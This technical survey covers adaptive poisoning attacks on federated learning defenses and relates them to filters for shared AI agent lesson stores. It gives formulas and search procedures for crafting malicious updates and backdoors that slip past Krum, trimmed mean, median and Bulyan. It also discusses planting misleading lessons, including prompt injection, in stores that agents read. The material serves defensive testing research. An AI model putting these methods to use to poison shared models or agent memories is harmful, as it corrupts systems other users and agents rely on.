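# Adaptive attacks on federated learning defenses and the testing of filters for shared agent lessons

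## Federated learning, robust aggregation and shared lesson stores

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains the model a little on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check directly whether a participant did the training honestly. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many formulas for combining the contributions safely when some participants are malicious. Many of them did well in their first tests but failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

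A similar problem has appeared among AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that has worked out how to get past an obscure error can write down the solution as a *lesson*. Operators have begun to pool lessons in a shared memory, or *lesson store*, so that other agents don't have to repeat the work. Anyone who can add to the store can also try to mislead every agent that reads from it, so the operator needs a *filter* to decide which lessons agents store, retrieve or act on. Lesson filters are new, but federated learning defenses have faced attacks for nearly a decade, and their history is a useful guide to how a filter might fail and how to test one.

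### One round of training

The participants in federated learning are *clients*. At the start of a round the server picks some of them at random and sends each the current model, a long list of numerical parameters. Every selected client then trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, computes from the gradient of the error which way each parameter should move, takes a short step that way, and repeats. After one or more passes over its data it sends the new parameters back. The server averages what it receives, giving client k a weight pₖ equal to its share of the training examples:

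w = Σ pₖwₖ

The next round starts from w. A client's *update* is the difference between the model it received and the one it sent back. It has one coordinate for each parameter, or about 1.7 million in one of the small digit-recognition networks of the 2016 paper. In many later papers, clients send a single gradient per round instead. The two procedures are equivalent when clients take one training step per round.

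Honest updates differ because people type different things, and some type far more than others. This spread, the *honest variance*, helps an attacker hide, since a server that discards odd updates must distinguish malicious updates from ordinary variation. The original design also gave the server little information for checking updates. The averaging step does not need to know who sent which update, and McMahan and colleagues even suggested sending updates through an anonymizing network to protect privacy. They listed corrupted updates among the practical problems they did not address.

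Plain averaging cannot cope with even one corrupt client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed nonzero weights. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way at all, including the most harmful.) The proof takes one line. Suppose m clients send vectors V₁ to Vₘ and the attacker controls the last of them. To make the average equal any vector U, the attacker sends

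Vₘ = mU − (V₁ + … + Vₘ₋₁)

and everything else cancels. With five honest values that add up to 5.0, an attacker who wants an average of −3 sends −23, since (5 − 23)/6 = −3. Blanchard and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees the other updates first, which a real one often cannot do. Without that knowledge the attacker loses precision, but a large enough vector still wrecks the model.

### Rules that limit the attacker

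A *robust aggregation* rule replaces the average with a formula that gives no small group of clients unlimited influence. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two such rules, both of which work on one coordinate at a time. Write xⁱₖ for coordinate k of client i's update. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value among the clients:

gₖ = median(x¹ₖ, …, xᵐₖ)

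The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* sorts the same m values, drops the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β, and averages the rest:

gₖ = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)m)

The median and the trimmed mean both need an honest majority. The trimmed mean is safe only if β is at least the attacker's share and below one half, so whoever sets β has to guess that share, and guessing far too high reduces accuracy. The median needs no such guess. Its guarantee holds when the attacker's share is below one half by a margin that shrinks as more clients take part and grows with the number of parameters. For a network of 1.7 million parameters, the theorem of Yin and colleagues gives a guarantee only with more than six million clients.

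No aggregation rule can guarantee a result close to the right answer once attackers make up half of the clients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) contains a short proof. If half of the clients report −1 and the other half report 1, either half could be the honest one, and no single result can be close to the right answer in both cases.

In a small example below that limit, seven clients each send a value for one coordinate. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, for an honest mean of 1.0. The other two are attackers. If both send 100, the plain average is 205/7, or about 29.3. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values averages the remaining 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to get 1.1. If both attackers instead send 1.2, the sorted list is 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2. The middle three values are unchanged, so the trimmed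 mean is again 1.1.

The trimmed mean's guarantee holds, since no pair of numbers could push the result above 1.1 or below 0.9. The attackers still have limited influence, and the result is 10% too large. Trimming protects against extreme values but leaves some exposure to moderate ones. If both attackers send 1.2, which doesn't look out of place in the list, the trimmed mean is 1.1, while the plain average is 1.06, closer to the truth.

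Yin and colleagues proved that some such error is unavoidable. If each of m clients holds n examples and the attacker's share is α, no rule can guarantee an error below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The first term is the error due to the attacker, equal to the share α multiplied by 1/√n, the scale of the spread among honest clients. More data per client shrinks this term because it makes honest clients agree more closely. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which would exist without an attacker.

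The same mechanism that causes a 10% error can reverse a training step when honest clients disagree about the direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers who send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, a value that came from an honest client but is opposite in sign to the honest mean.

Yin and colleagues ran a less demanding experiment. They split the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits evenly and at random over 40 machines, and had two of them train on wrong labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y. Under plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. This was a *static test*, meaning that the attack was not adapted to the aggregation rule. The random split also made the honest machines' updates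 similar, which limits how far an attacker can shift the median or trimmed mean.

Blanchard and colleagues had taken another route a year earlier and compared whole vectors. One could simply pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can defeat that rule together: one sends something so remote that it drags the center of the group away, and the other sits at the displaced center and wins. *Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, therefore ignores distant updates. With m clients and up to f attackers, client i gets the score

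s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the m − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

and Krum outputs the single update with the lowest score. It requires m > 2f + 2, so 100 clients can include up to 48 attackers.

A rule that rewards closeness to neighbors, as Krum does, favors attackers who agree with each other. For the seven values, each score is the sum of three squared distances. When the attackers send 100, the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.06, and Krum returns one of them. When the attackers send 1.2, three values are identical, and each has two neighbors at distance zero and one at distance 0.1. Their score of 0.01 is the lowest, so Krum returns 1.2, the highest value that any honest client sent.

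Krum's proof also requires the length of the true gradient to exceed η√d·σ, where d is the number of parameters, σ is the spread of honest updates per coordinate, and η is a factor that depends on m and f. For seven clients, two of them attackers, η is about 7.3. The five honest values above have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, so they already fail the condition, since 7.3 × 0.16 is about 1.2, which is more than the mean. Gradients tend to shrink as training nears its end, which makes the condition harder to meet. The proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is not true of phone users. In practice many people prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

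Distance is also a blunt measure in a model with many parameters. Suppose honest updates differ from their mean by about 0.1 in each of a million coordinates. Their distance from the mean is then 0.1 × √1,000,000, or 100. An update that matched the mean everywhere else could be off by 100 in a single coordinate and look no more remote than an honest one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) showed that this room for poisoning grows with the number of parameters and proposed *Bulyan* to close it. Bulyan first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the winner into a selected set, until the set holds m − 2f updates. It then goes through the coordinates one at a time:

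gₖ = average of the m − 4f selected values closest to their median in coordinate k

With Bulyan, an update that is far off in one coordinate loses its influence on that coordinate. Bulyan has a stricter limit, m ≥ 4f + 3, where m is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers it is set to tolerate, so 100 clients can include at most 24 attackers. It also discards many honest values when nobody attacks, because with m = 100 and f = 24 it computes each coordinate of the result from only four values.

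| Rule | Attackers tolerated among m clients | Seven values, both attackers send 100 | Seven values, both attackers send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | 29.3 | 1.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Somewhat under half | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the fraction β, below half | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum | f < (m − 2)/2 | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Bulyan | f ≤ (m − 3)/4 | Needs eleven clients | Needs eleven clients |

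### Degradation and backdoors

An attacker may want to degrade the whole model, so that it misreads digits or suggests nonsense to everyone. The server can detect this because accuracy on ordinary test data falls. An attacker may instead plant a *backdoor*, which changes the model's behavior only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a photo classifier might work normally except that it labels any car with a certain sticker as a bird. Test accuracy barely changes, since hardly any test photos show such a car.

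Loss of accuracy is enough to measure a degradation attack. For a backdoor, researchers report the *attack success rate*, here the fraction of the chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer, along with accuracy on all other inputs. The theorems about the median, the trimmed mean and Krum mainly concern degradation. They guarantee that the combined update stays near the honest gradient, or at least points in roughly the same direction, but a small change to a few parameters can satisfy such a bound and still alter the model's output on a rare input.

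### From updates to lessons

A lesson store runs in a loop much like a training round, but with text instead of numbers. Agents work on tasks, software distills their session records into lessons, and a filter admits some of these to the store, where all agents can retrieve them. The sessions that follow supply material for the next cycle.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a loop, *SkillClaw*, at Alibaba in April 2026 for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. Its lessons are *skills*, files of instructions for recurring jobs, and all users' agents share the same set. During the day SkillClaw records each session in full: the request, the agent's actions, the results and errors that came back, and the final response. The full record is useful because a wrong argument or a missing step often doesn't show in the final response. The system then groups the sessions by the skill they used,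 so that successes and failures with the same skill appear together. A language model agent, the *evolver*, reads each group and refines the skill, creates a new one, or makes no change.

SkillClaw filters skill updates at night. It runs the old and new versions of a skill on tasks from the day's sessions, in users' idle environments, and a model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, the system merges it and sends it to all agents for the next day. Otherwise, the system does not deploy the new version.

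Ma and colleagues tried this with eight simulated users over six days, with Qwen3-Max doing the tasks, the editing and the judging. They argue that the deployed skills cannot get worse over time because only improvements are accepted. That is true at most for the tasks in the nightly comparison, and only to the extent that the model judges them correctly. A skill that did well on those tasks but badly on some other input would pass, just as a backdoored model passes an accuracy test. The tasks also come from users' own sessions, so a hostile user could supply part of the evidence for a change and part of the test it must pass. The experiment included no hostile users.

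Pooling lessons helps agents. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, compared agents that could draw on other users' lessons with agents that had only their own user's. Their system, ShareMem, consolidates lessons first within each user's memory and then in a shared pool, and keeps personal preferences out of the pool. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. It helped most where agents had little relevant experience of their own. Such agents also have the least basis for doubting a bad lesson, and Hu and colleagues list source quality as one limit on the benefits of sharing.

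ShareMem gives an agent at most five lessons for a task, and the agent receives each one whole. In a plain average over a thousand equally weighted clients, each update counts for only a thousandth of the result. In this respect, a lesson store is closer to Krum, which outputs one client's vector, than to an average. A lesson also affects only tasks similar enough for it to be retrieved, so a malicious lesson may act like a backdoor without any special effort by the attacker and may barely change the agents' overall success rate.

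### Mozilla.ai's cq

SkillClaw and ShareMem each serve the users of a single deployment. Mozilla.ai wants to share lessons among organizations that have no other connection. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a draft from March 2026, describes its planned system, cq. It would work like Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, but with agents as both writers and readers. Each lesson in cq has a summary, a fuller explanation, a recommended action, and a count of the agents and organizations that have confirmed it. A lesson starts in an agent's private store, can move to an organization's shared store, and can then enter a public commons if a person approves it.

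The proposal lists four safeguards against poisoning:

- Anomaly detection flags any single contributor who supplies a disproportionate number of lessons.
- Diversity requirements call for confirmation from varied sources, so that three agents from three independent organizations may count for more than 800 agents from two.
- Human reviewers decide whether a lesson moves up.
- Automated guardrails look for harmful content, vendor bias, personal data and prompt injection (text that hijacks the agent reading it) when an agent proposes a lesson, with further checks at promotion and at retrieval.

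Wilson also wants contributors to have a verifiable identity and a reputation that grows when other agents confirm that their lessons worked.

The diversity requirement serves the same purpose as the honest majority in federated learning and has the same weakness. It works as long as an attacker cannot pass for many independent organizations, so it depends heavily on the identity system. Wilson acknowledges that a human reviewer can judge whether a lesson looks correct, general and safe, but cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation. Wilson also considers having contributors put down a deposit that they lose if a lesson proves bad, but warns that a rich company could treat the losses as a cost of promoting its products.

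In March 2026 much of this existed only as a design. An independent note on the software, *cq*, described a working local store, an optional store for teams and a dashboard for reviewers, but listed the public commons, the identity layer and the guardrails as plans. Mozilla.ai's launch post for its hosted service, *cq exchange*, was online by May 22, 2026. It said that any agent could query the commons but only Mozilla.ai could add lessons, while the company worked on a way for outsiders to nominate theirs. At that date, the planned safeguards therefore had no outside contributions to screen.

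## How a poisoned update hides within honest variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a malicious update can do a lot of damage even when it differs from the honest ones by no more than their normal random noise. Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan were designed on the expectation that a harmful update would lie far from the honest ones, at least in some coordinates. Smaller changes seemed unlikely to do much damage because stochastic gradient descent copes well with a little random noise. In the paper's attack, all the malicious clients send the same vector, which differs from the honest mean by a moderate amount in every coordinate, so no single number in it looks unusual. The same vector works against all three rules, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the server uses.

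Baruch and colleagues assumed that all clients' data come from one distribution, as when a company splits a dataset among its own machines. This setting is harder for an attacker than one where the clients are many people's phones, because honest updates resemble each other more closely.

### What the attackers send

Let μₖ be the mean of the honest updates in coordinate k, and σₖ their standard deviation. Every malicious client sends

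μₖ + zσₖ

with the same z in all coordinates. Unlike the all-seeing attacker of Blanchard and colleagues, this one needs only the data on the clients it controls. It trains on those data honestly, and the mean and standard deviation of the results serve as estimates of μₖ and σₖ for the whole population.

Twelve malicious clients can only roughly estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. If those values follow a normal distribution, the estimated mean is typically off by σ/√12, or 0.29σ, and the estimated standard deviation by about a fifth. These errors vary in direction across coordinates and rounds, so they tend to cancel, while the deliberate shift always has the same sign. It is less clear from the experiments how well the attack works with such estimates. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of *A Little Is Enough*, one referee complained that the evaluation did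 not state whether the malicious clients knew only their own data.

### How large the shift can be

Baruch and colleagues looked for the largest z that would still let the attackers control the median. Suppose there are m clients, f of them malicious. If more than half of all clients report the attackers' value or something higher, the median is at least that high. The attackers supply f of these clients themselves, so they need

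s = ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 − f

honest clients who happen to lie even further out. In a normal distribution, a fraction Φ(z) of honest values falls below μ + zσ. The expected number beyond it is therefore (m − f)(1 − Φ(z)), and setting this equal to s gives

Φ(z) = (m − f − s)/(m − f)

The paper's worked example has 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two of the 26 honest clients to send updates further from the mean than the malicious ones. That gives Φ(z) = 24/26, or about 0.923, so z is about 1.43.

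The preprint gives 1.75 for the same case because it divides by all 50 clients. 48/50 is 0.96, and Φ(1.75) is about 0.96. Dividing by 50 counts the 24 attackers among the clients who might land beyond the shifted value, although they all sit exactly on it. At z = 1.75, only about one of the 26 honest clients should lie further out, and the attack needs two.

The conference version seems to have corrected this. A NeurIPS referee who found the notation unclear wrote out the condition with only the honest clients in the denominator. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) restate it in that form.

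The preprint says the attackers can set the median "with high probability", but even the corrected value gives them less control than that. If the 26 honest values are independent and normal, the chance that at least two of them lie beyond 1.43σ is about 60%, and the chance that at least two lie beyond 1.75σ is 28%. But a network can have a million coordinates, and controlling the median in 60% of them is more than enough for the attack.

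The experiments did not follow the formula either. They used 51 clients, about ten or twelve of them attackers, and shifts of 1.0σ or 1.5σ. For twelve attackers to control the median, 14 of the 39 honest clients would have to lie further out than the attackers, which limits the shift to 0.36σ. Baruch and colleagues justified 1.5 by citing the 1.75 in their worked example, where the attackers' share was twice as large. The attack still worked because attackers can do harm without controlling the median.

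### Why the three rules accept it

The version of the trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues tested averages the m − 2f values nearest the median. Suppose ten of 51 clients are malicious (m = 51, f = 10) and submit values one standard deviation (σ) above the honest mean. They pull the median up to about 0.31σ, so the 31 values that the rule keeps are centered too high. Those 31 include all ten malicious values and 21 honest ones that are also too high on average. The result is off by about 0.5σ, compared with about 0.2σ for a plain average of all 51 values. Trimming makes this attack more effective because many of the values it removes are low honest ones.

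Krum fails because it selects updates by distance, and in high dimensions even honest updates are far from the mean. Some honest client is nearly always close to the mean in any single coordinate, but with a million coordinates, none is close in all of them. If honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, each is about σ√d from the mean, and any two are about σ√(2d) apart. A vector shifted from the mean by σ in every coordinate is also σ√d from the mean and about σ√(2d) from each honest update, so Krum cannot distinguish it from an honest one by distance.

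The attackers also all submit the same update. With ten of them among 51 clients, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbors, then selects the update with the lowest score. In units of dσ², an honest update scores 39 × 2 = 78. A malicious update has nine identical copies at distance zero and 30 honest neighbors at squared distance 2, so it scores 60 and Krum selects it.

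This arithmetic doesn't explain every result. With twelve attackers and a shift of 1.5σ, the malicious vector would score 84.5 and an honest one 74, so Krum should reject the attack. But Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the malicious vector in that configuration on MNIST. The honest updates there must have violated the calculation's assumption that they are independent and equally spread.

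An honest update differs from the mean by many small random deviations, which largely cancel when the server averages clients or rounds. An attacker can move its update equally far from the mean in a direction it chooses. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) reports that an attacker who stays within that distance can steer training under a distance-based rule toward a bad model, even though the rule has a proof of convergence. In *Cronus*, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) list theoretical error rates for the median, Krum and Bulyan, all of which grow in proportion to σ√d.

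Bulyan, which was meant to close this gap, fails too. With 51 clients and twelve attackers, its first stage selects 27 updates. Krum tends to select the malicious vector, so all twelve copies can be among the 27, which raises the attacker's share from 24% to 44%. The attack then needs only two honest clients to lie further from the mean than the malicious value, and the formula allows a shift of about 1.1σ, up from 0.36σ among all 51 clients. The second stage averages only three values around the median in each coordinate, which leaves few honest values to dilute the attack.

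### Small errors that add up

An error of half a standard deviation does little in one round, but training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and an error of constant sign accumulates faster than noise. Suppose each round adds a bias b to a parameter, along with independent noise with standard deviation τ. After T rounds, the bias adds up to Tb, while the noise partly cancels and adds up to about τ√T. If b is a tenth of τ, the two totals are equal after 100 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds the total bias is ten times the total noise.

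Once the model has drifted, honest clients' gradients point back toward better parameters. Suppose a single parameter is at distance x from its best value and has an honest gradient of ax, where a measures how sharply the error rises. The drift stops when this gradient equals the bias b, at x = b/a. A parameter that strongly affects the error therefore barely moves, but one with a small a can drift far before the honest gradient balances the bias.

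The defenses that Baruch and colleagues tested judge each round separately, so they don't detect drift that accumulates across rounds. Reducing the variance among honest updates is a partial remedy. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) had clients send running averages of their recent gradients, which lowered that variance relative to the size of the gradient and countered this attack.

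### What the experiments found

Baruch and colleagues trained a network of about 80,000 parameters on MNIST and one of about a million on CIFAR10, a set of small color photos in ten classes. Without an attack, the networks reached 96.1% and 59.6% accuracy.

To see how large a shift would matter, Baruch and colleagues first applied it to all the clients at once, with no defense. A shift of 0.5σ lowered MNIST accuracy to 89.0%, and 1.5σ lowered it to 77.8%. CIFAR10 was much more sensitive, with accuracy falling to 28.4% at 0.5σ, 20.9% at 1σ and 17.5% at 1.5σ, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to variance among honest clients. Digits are easy, so clients soon agree on which way the parameters should move. Clients disagree more on photos, so σ is larger.

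When 20% of clients were malicious and shifted their updates by 1σ on CIFAR10, Krum lost 66% of its accuracy, Bulyan 52%, the trimmed mean 45% and plain averaging 28%. These losses must be relative, since accuracy started at only 59.6%. On that reading, Krum ended at about 20%, almost the same as when every client shifted by 1σ, as expected if Krum chose a malicious update in nearly every round. Krum lost 33% even when only 5% of clients were malicious. On MNIST, with 24% of clients malicious and a shift of 1.5σ, Krum again lost the most accuracy, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, while plain averaging lost only a little.

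The backdoor experiments used a far smaller shift. The attackers trained a backdoor into a copy of the model and kept every parameter within 0.2σ of the estimated mean. In one version, the backdoor was a single training image with a wrong label. The network gave the image that label more than 95% of the time, and accuracy on MNIST fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell to 57.9% under the trimmed mean and to about 54% under Krum and Bulyan.

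In the other version, any image with a bright square in one corner was to be classified as class 0. The attacker's share was 24%:

| Rule | MNIST: attack success rate | MNIST: accuracy on normal images | CIFAR10: attack success rate | CIFAR10: accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9% | 96.0% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 95.3% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
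| Bulyan | 99.9% | 95.3% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

The attack implanted the backdoor under all three robust rules. On MNIST, it left almost no sign for the server to detect. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell by four to eight points. Baruch and colleagues think this drop would go unnoticed when training on a new task, where the expected accuracy is unknown.

Plain averaging was the best defense in most of these tests because the honest clients diluted the shift. However, a single client can destroy an average by sending a huge update, and a stronger version of this attack also succeeded against plain averaging. On MNIST, when the attackers used a shift of up to 1σ and gave the backdoor more weight during their training, the attack succeeded on 100% of the marked images while normal accuracy stayed at 95.6%.

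The attack had other weaknesses. The conference version by Baruch and colleagues added CIFAR100, a dataset with 100 classes. As on the other two datasets, fewer than 25% of clients were enough to degrade accuracy by 50%, but planting a backdoor in CIFAR100 visibly lowered accuracy. The formula for z also lets the attacker shift the update very little when there are few clients. With five clients and one attacker, two of the four honest clients would have to lie further out than the attacker's update, so z is zero. *FedSECA* (2024), which studies training among a small number of institutions, found a z computed from the client count ineffective and chose a value slightly above 1 by trial.

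One referee called the experiments oversimplified because they used a few models, small datasets and one fixed arrangement of clients. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) later reproduced the main effect on MNIST. With 30% of clients malicious and z = 1.5, accuracy under the trimmed mean and Krum dropped significantly after the early rounds. The paper's new algorithm kept its accuracy, but the attack was fixed and not adapted to that algorithm.

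### The room that honest variance leaves

Another referee, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the result was a tautology, because defenses fail when their assumptions do not hold. Krum's proof does require the spread to be small compared with the gradient. But the spread was too large even on MNIST, one of the easiest datasets in machine learning, with the data divided among clients in the way most favorable to the defense.

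The problem extends beyond these three rules. A server that accepts ordinary honest updates also has to accept malicious ones that deviate by about as much, unless it has evidence other than an update's distance from the rest. The more honest clients vary, the further a malicious update can deviate and still be accepted. The referees mentioned a scheme called DRACO that avoids the problem by having several machines compute the same gradients, so honest answers should agree and any discrepancy is suspicious. Phones cannot compute gradients on each other's private data, so federated learning has to tolerate the variance.

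Some of that variance would remain even if every client had unlimited data, because clients' data can come from different distributions, as when their users write in different languages. The attacker's term in the bound of Yin and colleagues shrinks with more data per client only because the bound assumes that all clients sample from one distribution. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, pointed out that most defenses assume identically distributed data across clients, and they designed new attacks for the realistic case where the distributions differ.

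A small example shows that some error is then unavoidable. Ten clients each send one value, two of them malicious. The server receives eight zeros and two fives. Perhaps the fives come from the attackers, and the honest mean is 0. Or perhaps the fives come from honest clients with unusual data and the attackers are two of those who sent zero, in which case the honest mean is 10/8, or 1.25. The server sees the same ten numbers either way, so whatever it answers is off by at least 0.625 in one of the two cases. In general, if the attacker's share is α and the standard deviation among honest clients is ζ, the same argument gives an error of at least

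(ζ/2) × √(α/(1 − 2α))

At a share of 20% this is 0.29ζ, and at 40% it is 0.71ζ. More data or a better aggregation rule cannot remove it.

A defense can also do harm when nobody attacks. The median of the ten values is 0, so if all ten clients are honest, the two with unusual data have no influence on the model. Özfatura and colleagues warn that rules of this kind may label such clients as adversaries and discard them.

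Bounds based on a single fixed ζ have a weakness of their own, because the differences between clients can change during training. Allouah and colleagues (2023) note that the usual assumption fails even for least-squares regression, the fitting of a straight line, and they call the existing guarantees extremely conservative. They let the spread depend on the gradient instead. The average squared difference between a client's gradient and the honest mean gradient may be as large as

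G² + B² × (length of the honest mean gradient)²

A larger B reduces the share of attackers that any rule can withstand. In the second reading of the ten values, the squared spread is three times the squared mean, which fits G = 0 and B² = 3. If the fives were 5,000s, the values would still fit, but the unavoidable error would be a thousand times larger. The error can be made arbitrarily large in this way, so when B² = 3, no rule can limit the damage from 20% malicious clients. By the same reasoning, the limit on the malicious share for other values of B is 1/(2 + B²), which equals one half only when B is zero.

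## Attacks computed against a known aggregation rule

The z-based attack of Baruch and colleagues uses the same shift whatever rule the server applies. Attackers who know the rule can do better by running it on their own computers, seeing which updates it accepts, and sending the most harmful of those. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of such attacks. It treats poisoning as an optimization problem in which the attackers, given the rule, look for malicious updates that push the combined update as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise take.

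Against Krum, the attackers take the mean of the honest updates they know and move each coordinate by an amount γ in the direction opposite to its sign. They start with a large γ and halve it until Krum selects the result. In the earlier example with seven clients, the honest values were 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their mean is 1, so the two attackers would send 1 − γ. Krum rejects this value when γ is 1, 0.5 or 0.25 and selects it when γ is 0.125, so the result is 0.875. The trimmed mean and the median don't select whole updates, so against those rules the attackers choose a value for each coordinate separately.

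On four datasets, these attacks substantially raised the error rates of models trained under four robust rules. Fang and colleagues also adapted two defenses from ordinary data poisoning. In both, the server applies a robust rule with and without a given update, compares the two resulting models on test examples, and discards the most harmful updates. One defense worked in some cases, but neither was reliable.

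This check later turned out to fail when attackers send enormous vectors. A rule such as Multi-Krum removes these vectors in both calculations, so leaving one out changes almost nothing. Malicious and honest updates then get nearly equal scores, and some of the enormous vectors pass the check. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) reports that this attack cut accuracy on CIFAR10 from 66.8% to 10.5%, about the same as random guessing.

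### Reference, direction and scale

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built a general method for computing attacks on any rule. Every malicious client sends

u = r + γp

where r is the *benign reference* (the mean of the honest updates the attackers know), p is a malicious direction, and γ is a scaling factor. Ideally, the attackers would choose p and γ together to move the server's result as far as possible from r. Most robust rules involve sorting or selecting, so the attackers cannot use gradients to solve that problem. They fix p instead and search for the best γ.

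What counts as best depends on the rule:

- For Krum, it is the largest γ at which Krum still selects a malicious update.
- For Multi-Krum and Bulyan, it is the largest γ at which all the malicious updates enter the selected set, where they crowd out honest ones.
- For the trimmed mean and the median, it is the γ that moves the result furthest from r.

The search approaches the limit from both sides. In the seven-client example, it would raise γ again from 0.125 and find that Krum accepts any value up to 0.2. At 0.2, the result is 0.8, an error of 20% instead of 12.5%. Above 0.2, the honest client at 0.8 has a lower score than the attackers, so Krum selects it instead.

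Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions: straight against the reference, against the sign of each coordinate, and against the standard deviation of each coordinate, which moves coordinates furthest where honest clients disagree most. The third resembles the z-based attack, but it finds the multiplier by search instead of using the formula for z. The choice of direction greatly affects the damage. On MNIST under Krum, moving straight against the reference raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while moving against the signs lowered it by 24.1. On CIFAR10 under Multi-Krum, moving against the standard deviations lowered accuracy most, by 36.8 points, compared with 14.2 and 16.3 for the other two directions.

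Attackers cannot try each direction on the real system and start again, but they can test directions in a simulation. To attack a system of 100 clients with 20 malicious ones, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simulated a smaller system with 20 honest and four malicious clients, using only data the attackers held. The direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most damage in the full system. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can therefore prepare with little access to the real server.

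### Attacks that do not use the rule

An operator could keep the aggregation rule secret. To measure how much that would help, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defined four attackers. The strongest, *agr-updates*, knows the rule and sees every honest update. The *agr-only* attacker knows only the rule, the *updates-only* attacker sees only the honest updates, and the *agnostic* attacker has neither. Attackers who cannot see the honest updates estimate them from their own clients' data, as in the z-based attack.

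For attackers who don't know the rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replaced it with a general assumption, that a robust rule will accept an update that lies among the honest ones. They proposed two versions. *Min-Max* looks for the largest γ that keeps the malicious update u no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖u − Vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖

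*Min-Sum* limits the sum of squared distances instead:

Σⱼ ‖u − Vⱼ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

The Min-Sum condition is equivalent to keeping the malicious update no farther from the honest mean than the most remote honest update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to n updates equals n times the point's squared distance from their mean, plus a constant. Min-Max often allows a greater distance. If two honest outliers lie on opposite sides of the mean, each at distance D, a malicious update at right angles to them can be up to √3·D, or about 1.7D, from the mean.

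If honest updates vary independently, the Min-Sum limit allows a shift of about one standard deviation in every coordinate. For 50 clients, ten of them malicious, the formula of Baruch and colleagues allows only 0.25 standard deviations. Min-Sum allows a larger shift because it is not designed to control the median. It only requires that the malicious update be no farther overall from the honest updates than the most outlying honest update is.

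### What secrecy is worth

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested seven rules with 20% of clients malicious. For CIFAR10, they divided the images at random among 50 clients. The losses below are drops in accuracy under Bulyan, in percentage points. Bulyan reached 66.9% accuracy without an attack.

| Attack | Uses knowledge of the rule | Loss when attackers see honest updates | Loss when they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
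| Fang and colleagues | Yes | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Baruch and colleagues (z-based) | No | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| Tailored to Bulyan | Yes | 45.6 | 34.6 |
| Min-Max | No | 35.5 | 40.6 |
| Min-Sum | No | 44.5 | 41.1 |

The paper's introduction lists losses of 11.8, 30.0, 45.6 and 44.5 points as if none of the attackers had seen the honest updates, but the detailed results show that the attackers behind the last two figures had. Hiding the aggregation rule gains little whether or not attackers can see those updates. Min-Sum came within 1.1 points of the tailored attack when they could, and did 6.5 points more damage than the tailored attack when they could not.

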